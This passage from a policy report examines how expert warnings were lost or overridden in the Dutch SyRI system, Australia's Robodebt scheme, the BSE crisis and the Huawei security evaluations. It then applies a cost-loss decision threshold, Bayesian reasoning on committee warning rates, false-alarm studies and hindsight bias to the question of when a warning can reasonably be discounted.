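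Because the Council of State had advised on a text, it was also unsure what it had advised on. In a later opinion on digitisation, it cited SyRI as an example and wrote that the system was in line with deep learning, in which software finds patterns in data by itself. The cabinet replied that the council was mistaken and that SyRI only compared existing facts. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that the government was not using deep learning at the time, but added that the legislation would have allowed it. The council may therefore have described what the law allowed rather than how the system worked.

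### The partnerships law

A few months before the judgment, the Council of State had advised on a broader bill, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (law on data processing by partnerships). The bill would give partnerships of public bodies such as the police, the tax administration and municipalities a legal basis for pooling and analysing personal data to combat crime and fraud. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Advies Afdeling advisering Raad van State en nader rapport* (2020), the council's opinion dates from 21 November 2019 and the government's reply from 21 April 2020. The SyRI judgment came between the two, so the government knew of the ruling when it sent the bill to parliament.

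Critics called the bill "Super SyRI". The government argued that the partnerships already existed and needed clear rules, the same argument made for the SyRI law. When the bill reached the Senate, the data protection authority advised against it, but parliament eventually passed it. The court had objected to missing safeguards, not to linking data as such, so its judgment left room for a more detailed law. But officials had again started the practice before consulting on its legal basis.

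### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It began in 2015 as a budget measure, according to a summary of the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. It relied heavily on income averaging, which takes a person's income for a longer period from tax records and divides it evenly among the fortnights in that period.

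Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims a benefit for the other half, reporting everything correctly. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars. Averaging turns this into 1,000 dollars for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no income, so it produces a debt she does not owe. Anyone who knew the benefit rules could find this error with pencil and paper, so advisers did not need access to the software.

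Two departments shared responsibility, with Human Services making the payments and Social Services looking after the policy and legislation. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, managers at Human Services made it clear that their department would develop the proposal alone. Social Services took legal advice separately, and in November 2014 government lawyers told it that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

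The objection did get through. On 16 January 2015 Human Services sent its minister, Marise Payne, a brief that mentioned a possible need to change the law, and Social Services raised the same concern with Human Services throughout January and February. Yet the proposal that went to cabinet contained, in the Commission's words, "a complete reversal of the legal position" and did not explain it. North Coast Voices, an Australian blog, reproduces this passage of the report, along with the Commission's finding about Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The Commission rejected this evidence as untrue and found he knew Social Services had advised that the plan needed new legislation. Morrison has disputed the findings against him.

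If the Commission is right, the minister overrode the lawyers' warning and his cabinet colleagues never heard it. The lawyers were civil servants, not an advisory body, but the case shows especially clearly how a warning can go unheard, because an inquiry with the power to compel evidence traced this one from document to document.

### Why later objections did not stop it

People could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging could not prove that a debt existed. But each ruling at the tribunal's first level settled only one case, and the tribunal did not publish these rulings. After losing, the department could cancel or recalculate that person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. It did not take these cases to the tribunal's second level, where a published decision would have attracted more attention.

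Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) address this weakness. The Commission wanted both departments to have a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions, and Social Services to bring those decisions to the attention of its secretary, the department's most senior official. It also wanted the body replacing the tribunal to publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant points of law.

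The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and reported in 2017. The report led to better letters and clearer explanations, but it did not settle whether averaging was lawful. An ombudsman depends on the agency under investigation for documents and can only recommend changes. The Commission proposed a legal duty on department heads to ensure their staff help the Ombudsman as best they can, a stronger power to obtain information, and a log of all communications during such inquiries. According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, the Commission's report also contains damning comments on the Ombudsman's office.

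The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, five years after the first legal advice. The government repaid money it had collected through averaging and settled a class action. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the Royal Commission's findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, says the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and accuses earlier ministers of ignoring warnings from public servants, community organisations and legal experts. The statement comes from the party that was in opposition while the scheme ran, but the Commission's verdict was hardly milder. The government's formal response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

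### Avoiding the question

The Dutch ministry consulted its advisers, as the law required, but did not follow their advice. Human Services avoided asking people who were likely to object. Avoiding them can be safer for an official who wants a policy to go ahead, because an unfavourable opinion on file is hard to explain later.

An agency can also ask for advice but avoid receiving a formal reply. Lawyers often send a draft first, and if the agency never requests the final version, it can say that it has no settled advice. The Royal Commission made two recommendations to address this. Within three months of receiving draft advice, the agency should either have it finalised or record why it decided not to.

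Other recommendations would require each new cabinet proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that point. If there is such advice, the proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal office, has reviewed it and agrees. These rules would have made the reversal of 2015 much harder to hide. They would do less against a department that never seeks advice, since it would have nothing to attach, but it would still have to state that the plan was lawful, and someone would be accountable for that statement.

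Beyond legal texts, the Commission recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms of their automated systems available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. The Dutch government's objection that people who know the rules can evade them has some merit as an argument against publication, but much less as an argument against letting an independent body examine a system in confidence. The Hague court left room for such an examination when it held that other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of public insight into the risk model.

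Such an examination requires staff, however. When Tomesen joined the data protection authority it had about 80 employees, and by 2016 it had 72. About 15 of them supervised the whole public sector, including health care, justice and the municipalities. One employee handled bills on social security, for at most two days a week in busy periods. That was enough time to read the SyRI bill and see what was wrong with it, but not to test the risk model as well.

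## What is lost between the experts' text and the decision

Even when advisers are consulted in time and understand the plan, their warning can weaken before it matters, usually in small steps that don't require anyone to lie. The experts settle on wording that every member can sign, and officials shorten it for a briefing or a parliamentary answer. Then somebody asks the minister in public whether the technology is safe, and the minister repeats the sentence that answers the question but leaves out the one that qualifies it.

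### The Southwood working party

The best-documented example concerns the practice of feeding cattle a protein meal that renderers made from carcass waste. In 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cows, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), and by 1988 the meal was the main suspected cause. The government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on the disease and on any danger to people. The group was temporary, unlike the standing bodies in the earlier sections, but like them it could only advise.

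The scientists had little evidence. British sheep had carried a related disease, scrapie, for over 200 years, and nobody had found a case of it spreading to people. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, beef was probably safe. But the European Environment Agency later pointed out that nobody could predict which species a strain of scrapie would infect after it had jumped to a new host. Nobody knew which cattle tissues were free of infection, or whether a small enough dose would be harmless.

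The group may also have worked under pressure to keep costs down. Southwood told the public inquiry that Sir Derek Andrews, the agriculture ministry's most senior official, had said at the start that he hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said that no record supported it, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). The scientists still pushed the ministry on some points. Southwood recalls in *'Too secret...too late'* that the first ban on animal remains in cattle feed was to last only six months, and that the group had to press for an indefinite one.

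Southwood's *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (1989) said that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. How much precaution is sensible depends on both the probability and the size of the harm, so a reader who sees only the first judgment has little reason to act.

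| Date in 1989 | Who | Likelihood of harm to people | Consequences if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Southwood's working party | "Most unlikely" | "Extremely serious" |
| 10 March | Agriculture minister, to the Commons | "Most unlikely" | "Serious" |
| 4 April | Donald Thompson, junior agriculture minister | "Most unlikely" | Not mentioned |

The March answer in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, is a fair summary except that it omits "extremely". The government gave the House of Lords an almost identical text, also in Hansard, so officials probably drafted one summary for both houses.

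The April answer did more damage. Ron Davies, an opposition MP, had asked about the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. The question mattered because the government was destroying cattle with suspected BSE but not infected animals that still seemed healthy. Thompson replied with a single sentence, recorded in Hansard, giving the working party's general conclusion that effects on human health were most unlikely. The reply, about five weeks after publication, left out the caveat, which would have helped answer Davies's question.

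In June the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, told the Commons that the government had acted on all the working party's recommendations (Hansard). The Southwood group would therefore count as a complete success if judged by the share of its recommendations accepted. But the caveat was not a recommendation, so nobody had to carry it out. MacGregor went further than his advisers by announcing a ban on using certain cattle offal, such as brain and spinal cord, in any human food. The working party had asked for such a precaution only in baby food. He described the ban as "extreme prudence", which implied that it was hardly necessary.

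Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE, which reported in 2000, concluded that people had lost sight of the caveat in the Southwood report, and that for years the government and others cited the report as a scientific finding that the risk was remote. It also found that ministers had played down the offal ban's importance for public health, and it described how poorly slaughterhouses complied with the ban. The inquiry found that ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk was remote, so it did not accuse the government of lying, but it also found that they were preoccupied with avoiding a public scare.

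In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain. Nobody knows how many of them would have lived if the working party's caveat had been better remembered. Many probably ate infected beef before the working party reported, and Southwood wrote that one may never know whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused even one death. He blamed the ministry for reading scientific advice too optimistically, but his own group had written the optimistic sentence and had recommended no action to go with its more pessimistic caveat.

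### "Limited assurance" about Huawei

Something similar happened with a warning about telecoms equipment, although this time the caveat reached the government intact. British phone companies had bought a great deal of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Since 2010, security-cleared engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury had inspected the company's products for weaknesses. Huawei owned the centre, so in 2014 the government created an oversight board to check that it was competent and independent. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. The board advised the prime minister's National Security Adviser, who was then to assure ministers, Parliament and the public that the risks were being managed well.

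The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The Board used the same wording in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), it dropped that wording and wrote that it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

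The main reason was that the inspectors could not prove they were inspecting the right software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into a binary, the version that runs on the equipment. The inspectors studied source code, so their findings applied to a British phone network only if the binary running there came from that code. The centre could not check this by converting the source code again and comparing the results, because Huawei's own process did not reliably produce the same binary twice. Huawei examined four products from different parts of its range and found the same fault in all of them. After a great deal of work, the engineers could rebuild one of the four reliably, but no British operator was using that version yet. Huawei had also been sending the centre only part of its source code. When it sent everything again in 2017, every new package contained more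 code than before.

The board also worried about software from other suppliers in some of Huawei's products, including parts essential to security. Support for this software would end in 2020, but many of the products would stay in use for longer.

"Limited assurance" meant that the inspectors could not vouch for the equipment. The board's members described poor engineering and did not report finding a deliberate back door. A hurried reader could take the phrase to mean that the experts were mostly satisfied, especially as two of the board's three main conclusions that year praised the centre's expertise and independence.

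The 2018 text also shows that the board had raised the caveat before it changed the grade. The board wrote that its previous report had already described the assurance as limited because of the source code and rebuilding problems. For a year, that warning was in the report's technical pages, while the conclusion, written by the same people, used the words "sufficiently mitigated".

The board attached no action to the new grade. It expected Huawei to finish repairing its build process by mid-2020 but set no consequence for missing that date. It did not advise operators to stop buying from Huawei, and its terms of reference excluded their commercial relationship with the company. The NCSC still considered the inspection arrangement the best way to manage the risk. The evaluation centre sent its results to the operators and expected them to take the results into account. One operator had already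 installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems the centre had found, on the understanding that it would move to a newer version the centre could evaluate. By 2018 it had not done so.

The board asked Huawei to change its engineering, so the grade counts as a warning to the company, but it is much less clear what the board asked of the government.

The HCSEC Oversight Board gave the same grade in its next report and recorded no material progress. It also said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its own repair programme, as quoted in IT World Canada's *U.K. report find Huawei’s software development still creates security risks*. HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) found limited progress and again offered only limited assurance.

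In January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the new 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States tightened its sanctions and cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC advised that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by 2027. The ban followed expert advice about the effect of the sanctions, but the board had been reporting the engineering defects for years without a ban. Its findings may have influenced the January limits, since the NCSC also advised on those, but the board's grade did not require them.

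### Advice that is easy to set aside

Gerblinger (2022), in *How Government Experts Self-Sabotage*, puts part of the blame on how experts write. She argues that officials who expect an unwelcome reception often produce text that will fit whatever the government decides. In the Australian tax advice discussed earlier, officials answered a narrow question and left out the political context. After a storm blacked out South Australia in 2016, ministers blamed wind power, and officials sent them frequent updates on the damage without discussing renewable energy. Before the invasion of Iraq, Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation repeatedly pointed out gaps in the evidence about Iraqi weapons. The prime minister, John Howard, used these doubts to argue that demanding absolute proof before acting was unreasonable.

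Howard quoted his experts' uncertainty about Iraq because it helped the case for acting, while British agriculture ministers left out their experts' uncertainty about BSE when it would have strengthened the case for doing more. In both cases the advisers had honestly described what they did not know without saying what it implied for the decision, and the politicians supplied the implication. This supports Gerblinger's argument, but the Southwood group fits her account of motive less well. Its members were outside scientists without a ministry career to protect, and their caveat was short, plain and public.

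The Huawei board fits only her first pattern. Its members wrote at length about engineering but left aside the larger question of whether Britain should depend on a Chinese supplier, because the government had set their remit to exclude it. There is no sign that they were trying to avoid trouble. They were also unusually frank, publishing their findings in full with no confidential annex.

Gerblinger's comparisons also suggest that wording is only part of the explanation. She chose three cases in which the government had rebuffed the advice, then found some of the same evasions in advice it had accepted, on citizenship and same-sex marriage. Those evasions can't by themselves explain the rejections. The one forceful text she found, legal advice supporting the invasion of Iraq, was written for a government that already wanted that answer.

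Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto give more weight to the relationship between those who warn and those who listen. In *Warning about War* (2020), a study of warnings about armed conflict, they treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. They argue that its success depends on how recipients see its source, on the kind of conflict and on the political situation when it arrives. They reject the common explanation that leaders simply lack the will to act.

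The BSE case supports the view that a warning's source matters. Gerblinger mentions that the agriculture ministry's own officials had advised slaughtering affected cattle and that their minister ignored them. He agreed when Southwood's group of outside scientists recommended the same thing. The group's standing later worked against its caveat, because a reassurance from eminent independent scientists was worth quoting repeatedly. With Huawei, the source was highly credible and the government received the message in writing every year. What changed in 2020 was the political and commercial situation, which fits this report's account better than Gerblinger's.

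Neither book's evidence comes mainly from technology, and two cases can't settle which book is right. The cases do suggest that clear writing matters most when the decision-maker is still undecided.

### The price of sharper wording

Vague wording has advantages for a committee. The Huawei board worked by consensus, and all its members, including the deputy chair from Huawei, agreed the 2018 report. The company could hardly dismiss the finding as political after its own executive had signed it. A call to stop buying Huawei equipment would probably have split the board. GCHQ had the final say in a disagreement, but the phone companies would have taken the report less seriously if an intelligence agency had forced it through.

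Sharper wording can also go beyond the evidence. In 1989 Southwood's group could not honestly have written that BSE would kill people, or even that it probably would. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. Experts who overstate the evidence risk raising false alarms, which make their next warning easier to dismiss.

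A warning can be clear about consequences without claiming more certainty about likelihood. The BSE working party could have put its judgments of likelihood and consequences in a single sentence, so that anyone quoting one had to deliberately cut the other. It could also have said which new evidence should reopen the question. In May 1990 vets reported a brain disease similar to BSE in a domestic cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, the sheep disease, so the case weakened the comparison with sheep on which the reassurance rested. If the scientists had named infection of a new species as a reason to reconsider, ministers would have found it harder to keep citing the 1989 conclusion. The Huawei board would have needed the government's help to do the same, because its remit did not let it say what operators should buy if the repairs failed.

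Gerblinger thinks the analysts who wrote the Iraq assessments could have explained how they reached their judgments, so that readers understood what the uncertainty meant. She accepts that a government might still have rejected clearer advice, but citizens could then have judged its reasons for doing so more easily.

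## When it is reasonable to discount a warning

A government can understand a warning and still reasonably reject it. Precautions cost money and delay useful technologies, and experts sometimes warn of harms that never come. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a warning justifies the expense of acting on it, and the same rule shows what a minister must believe to reject a warning reasonably.

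### The action threshold

In this rule, p is the probability of harm given that the experts have warned of it, C is the cost of the precaution, and L is the loss the precaution would avoid. Taking the precaution costs C whether or not the harm occurs. Going without it costs p times L on average, since L is lost only if the harm occurs. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, the action threshold.

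In the driverless-bus example, suppose better sensors cost 10 million and accidents in heavy rain would otherwise cost 100 million. The minister should buy the sensors if she puts the chance of those accidents above 10%, so she should buy them at 17% but keep the old ones at 7%.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, uses the rule to measure how much a forecast is worth to people with different costs at stake. American courts have a version of it. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant's liability for an accident depends on whether the precaution would have cost less than the injury multiplied by its probability. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports that law textbooks still describe reasonable care this way.

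People who agree on the probability of harm can reasonably disagree about whether to act, because the decision also depends on what the precaution costs. A 30% chance of a loss justifies a precaution that costs 20% of that loss, but not one that costs 40%. A minister may therefore accept all of the engineers' technical findings and still reject their advice.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, and a partial one is worth its price only when the harm is more probable. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the threshold for a partial precaution as C/(L + C − M), where M is the total cost, including the precaution, if the harm happens anyway. If the new sensors would prevent only half of the damage, M is 60 million and the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. Engineers who want to persuade the minister therefore have to show both how badly the old sensors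 work and how well the new ones would.

The rule also counts a loss ten times as large as exactly ten times as bad, which makes it a poor guide when the loss would be ruinous. Course notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn future forecasters that the probability of a catastrophe can fall below a client's threshold even when the catastrophe would bankrupt the client. Anyone who could not recover from a loss has good reason to act at a lower probability than C/L.

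### How much a warning changes the probability

Without a warning, the best estimate of p is how often such harm usually occurs. ECMWF, the European weather centre, uses this as the baseline for judging its forecasts. A user who knows only the past frequency should take precautions if it is higher than C/L. Suppose 5% of new transport technologies cause serious harm. If the minister's threshold is 10%, her default is to go ahead, and a warning should change her mind only if it raises the probability above 10%.

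Whether it does depends on how often the committee warns about technologies that turn out to be harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

p = (prior × warning rate if harmful) / (prior × warning rate if harmful + (1 − prior) × warning rate if harmless)

where the prior is the 5% from before the warning. Take a selective committee that warns in 80% of harmful cases and 20% of harmless ones. The formula gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. An indiscriminate committee that also warns in 80% of harmful cases, but in 60% of harmless ones, gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.57), or about 6.6%. The minister should heed the selective committee and may reasonably discount the other, even if both send her the same letter.

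Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new technologies are harmful and 950 are harmless. A selective committee and an indiscriminate one each warn about 40 of the harmful ones. The selective committee also warns about 190 harmless ones, while the indiscriminate committee warns about 570. So 40 of the selective committee's 230 warnings are justified, compared with 40 of the indiscriminate committee's 610.

Heeding the selective committee means taking 230 precautions, of which 190, more than four in five, are unnecessary. It is still worthwhile, because at the prices in the bus example the precautions cost 2.3 billion and avoid losses of 4 billion. Heeding the indiscriminate committee would cost 6.1 billion and avoid the same losses. With these numbers, a committee can warn about up to 38% of harmless technologies and still be worth heeding. A minister who has seen several false alarms in a row therefore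 can't conclude from this alone that she should stop listening.

A committee can lean towards caution without being indiscriminate. A strict committee warns readily, so it misses very few harmful cases. For example, it might warn in 98% of harmful cases and 60% of harmless ones.

| Committee | Warns if harmful | Warns if harmless | Chance of harm after a warning | Chance of harm after an approval |
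|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Indiscriminate | 80% | 60% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 98% | 60% | 7.9% | 0.3% |

The strict committee's warnings are weak evidence of harm because it would probably have warned anyway, but its rare approvals are strong evidence of safety. Suppose a technology could do damage a hundred times as expensive as the precaution, so the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%. The 5% prior already justifies the precaution, and the minister wants to know when she can safely drop it. If the selective committee approves the technology, the chance of harm falls to 1.3% and she should keep the precaution, but if the strict committee approves it, the chance falls to 0.3% and she can drop it.

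By this standard, some of the bodies described earlier are hard to dismiss as habitually negative, though they may still be wrong when they object. The FDA's committees backed most of the new drugs they voted on, and the Dutch Council of State simply consents to a significant share of bills.

In practice a minister rarely knows the rates in the table. If she buys the new sensors and nobody gets hurt, she can't tell whether the old ones would have been safe. She can find out whether the committee was right only when she overrides a warning, and she probably overrides the ones she finds least convincing. A claim that experts always raise false alarms should be backed by a record of how often their warnings were wrong, which few governments keep.

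How much a second body's warning adds depends on whether it rests on separate evidence. If another committee, as selective as the first, reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence, the probability rises from 17% to 46%, but it stays at 17% if that committee has only read the first one's report. This calculation multiplies the odds, which Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* is correct only when the two sources' evidence is independent and both started from the same prior.

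### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often argue that regulators spend heavily on imaginary risks. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is about failures to act on real ones. It examined 14 hazards, including asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and drew 12 lessons from them. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable. The agency acknowledged this gap, and the second volume (2013) opened with a chapter on false alarms.

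In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called regulatory overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more), that the activity did not pose that risk. The 88 cases break down as follows.

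| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or in dispute | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The disease returned but did not cause the damage officials feared.

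Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. In 1963 the United States allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon. In 1968 it withdrew permission for the bacon because studies had found harm in animals fed irradiated food, including fewer surviving offspring. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and concluded that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. The FDA examined more than 400 animal studies and found only five sound enough to support safety by themselves. It allowed irradiated spices in 1983, and fruit, poultry and meat later.

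The mistake was costly, since the US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to 50 million dollars a year, mostly by reducing food poisoning. Many consumers still avoided irradiated food after regulators changed their minds. Hansen and Tickner think the 1968 withdrawal was reasonable on the evidence of the time, and that the harm was small because cleaner factories could also reduce food poisoning. They reach a similar conclusion about saccharin, a sweetener that had to carry a cancer label from 1977. It causes bladder cancer in rats, and scientists learned only later that the mechanism doesn't seem to apply to people.

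The rule can be applied to swine flu, the most expensive of the four cases for which Hansen and Tickner give figures. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. A standing committee of vaccine experts favoured vaccinating the whole US population, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, it was worth the money if the probability of a pandemic was above 4%, using the 1957 figure, or 7%, using the 1968 figure. Officials believed that a major epidemic had followed every new strain of flu, which gave them some reason to put the probability higher than that. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports of a rare nerve disease among people who had received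 the vaccine. Lawsuits and settlements roughly doubled the cost. Hansen and Tickner point out that the decision was not obviously an overreaction given the science of the time, though officials had left the vaccine's side effects out of their estimate of the cost.

The officials' handling of doubts is harder to defend. One committee member had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. The minutes show no real discussion of this, although storing the vaccine would have caused far fewer side effects. Officials also kept going after a British experiment on six volunteers produced only mild symptoms in four of them.

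### What the count leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but both they and their publisher, the European Environment Agency, have a point of view. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the same volume, attributes much of the opposition to precaution to "vested interests". The 88 cases first appeared in a journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the article classed risks as real for weak reasons, such as a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions or an ambiguous statistical association, so that even a nonexistent risk could count as real.

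Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and not all of their choices favour precaution. They left BSE among the undecided cases long after the British government had linked it to human deaths. But their definition excludes the MMR scare because no regulator acted on it, even though the scare was false and led parents in Britain to refuse the vaccine. The MMR case is among the most useful in the list for judging when to ignore a warning, because health agencies checked the claim and rightly carried on with vaccination.

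Four out of 88 is also not a false-alarm rate, because the 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, most of them from a handful of books. The calculation above needs the share of harmless technologies that drew a warning, which Hansen and Tickner did not collect. Their result shows that critics had overstated many of their examples, but not whether a typical advisory body is closer to the selective committee or the indiscriminate one.

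An adviser who misses a disaster gets more blame than one who delays a harmless product, which encourages warnings. Hansen and Tickner describe the opposite pressure on regulators, who know that once they acknowledge a risk, the public will expect action and the affected industry will accuse them of causing hysteria.

### Hindsight

The first *Late lessons* volume has the same defect in the opposite direction. Editors and advisers chose its cases, and they mostly chose warnings that had come true. Such a list, however long, cannot show that warnings deserve more weight. In the example of 1,000 technologies, the selective and indiscriminate committees would each have 40 warnings that came true, so their lists would look equally impressive, although a minister should heed only the selective committee. The committees differ in how many of their warnings came to nothing, 190 for the selective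 one and 570 for the indiscriminate one, and nobody writes case studies about those warnings.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in an experiment published in 1975 and reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were first told that one of the four had happened, which for most of them was untrue. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Participants who weren't told an outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in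 the account people thought mattered. In a second experiment, participants who had been told an outcome were asked to answer as if they didn't know it, and they overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication with 890 participants in 2021 and two failures since. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many other settings, from medical diagnosis to patent disputes.

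Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects people's judgment of an ignored warning. Their 76 participants, all Stanford students, heard a staged case about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city's disaster commission had warned that ice or debris under the bridge could cause a flood, and recommended that the city consider employing an operator through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so the students were told that the precaution was justified if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. One group had to decide in advance, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. The other group heard that the city had declined and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged that the city should have hired the operator.

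A judge's instruction to think of other ways events could have turned out made no difference, and 56% still found against the city. The experiment was small, and people are more likely to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. But everyone had the same evidence and the same threshold, and most people who knew about the flood found the city at fault for a choice that three quarters of those who didn't know had made.

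A flood in the first winter is still some evidence that floods were more likely than the city believed. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts should consider evidence from outcomes more systematically. A single flood is weak evidence, though, because floods also happen when the risk is 5%.

The safest way to judge an ignored warning is by what was written down at the time. Robodebt looks no better by this test, because the legal objection was on record before the scheme began. The British government's choices on BSE are easier to excuse, because its advisers had called the danger to people most unlikely. Anyone who knows about the 178 deaths will find it hard to read those words as ministers did in 1989. The advisers' reassurance does not excuse leaving out the caveat, which was in the same report.

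### The democratic case for overriding experts

The way forecasters and their clients divide the work supports politicians who want the final say. The forecaster estimates the probability of an event, and each client works out what protection would cost and how much they would lose without it. Similarly, engineers know how well a sensor works in the rain, but they have no special knowledge of how much a city should pay to prevent an injury, or whether the same money would save more lives in its hospitals. Voters can also remove a minister who gets this wrong, but not a committee.

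Even the probability in a warning may reflect a value judgment. Hansen and Tickner, who are sympathetic to precaution, accept that deciding whether a risk is large enough to matter is partly a policy question. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, argues that scientists doing pure research have good reason to avoid asserting effects that don't exist, but that the balance between false alarms and missed harms changes when people's welfare depends on the answer. A committee that decides how much evidence it needs before it warns is weighing these two errors, and an elected government may weigh them differently.

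This argument applies only to a minister who has heard the advice and weighed it. If the Royal Commission is right about Robodebt, most of the Australian cabinet never heard the legal objection. Accepting advice calls for the same care. When President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu experts in 1976, they voted unanimously for vaccination, but several felt that he had already made up his mind.

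The minister also has to give reasons so that voters can judge the decision. Under the decision rule, a minister who goes ahead must think that the harm is less likely than the experts say, that the precaution costs more, or that it would prevent less, and can say which. Lodewijk Asscher did some of this over SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, when he wrote that informing everyone whose data it used would take disproportionate effort. That was a claim about C, the cost of the precaution, and parliament could have challenged it. Donald Thompson's one-sentence answer on BSE gave MPs no such claim to challenge.

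Elected office gives a minister a better claim to decide about the cost of prevention (C) and the loss if harm occurs (L) than about the probability of harm (p). A minister who thinks the experts have overestimated the danger needs evidence, such as a record of their past warnings. The argument from elected office doesn't cover warnings that a plan is illegal, because a government that finds the law too restrictive can ask parliament to change it. It also doesn't cover companies, such as Axon when it announced its school drones, because their executives aren't elected. A minister's estimates of C and L may also be skewed, because the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread more widely, as the European Environment Agency observed in 2001.

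## Who pays for heeding a warning

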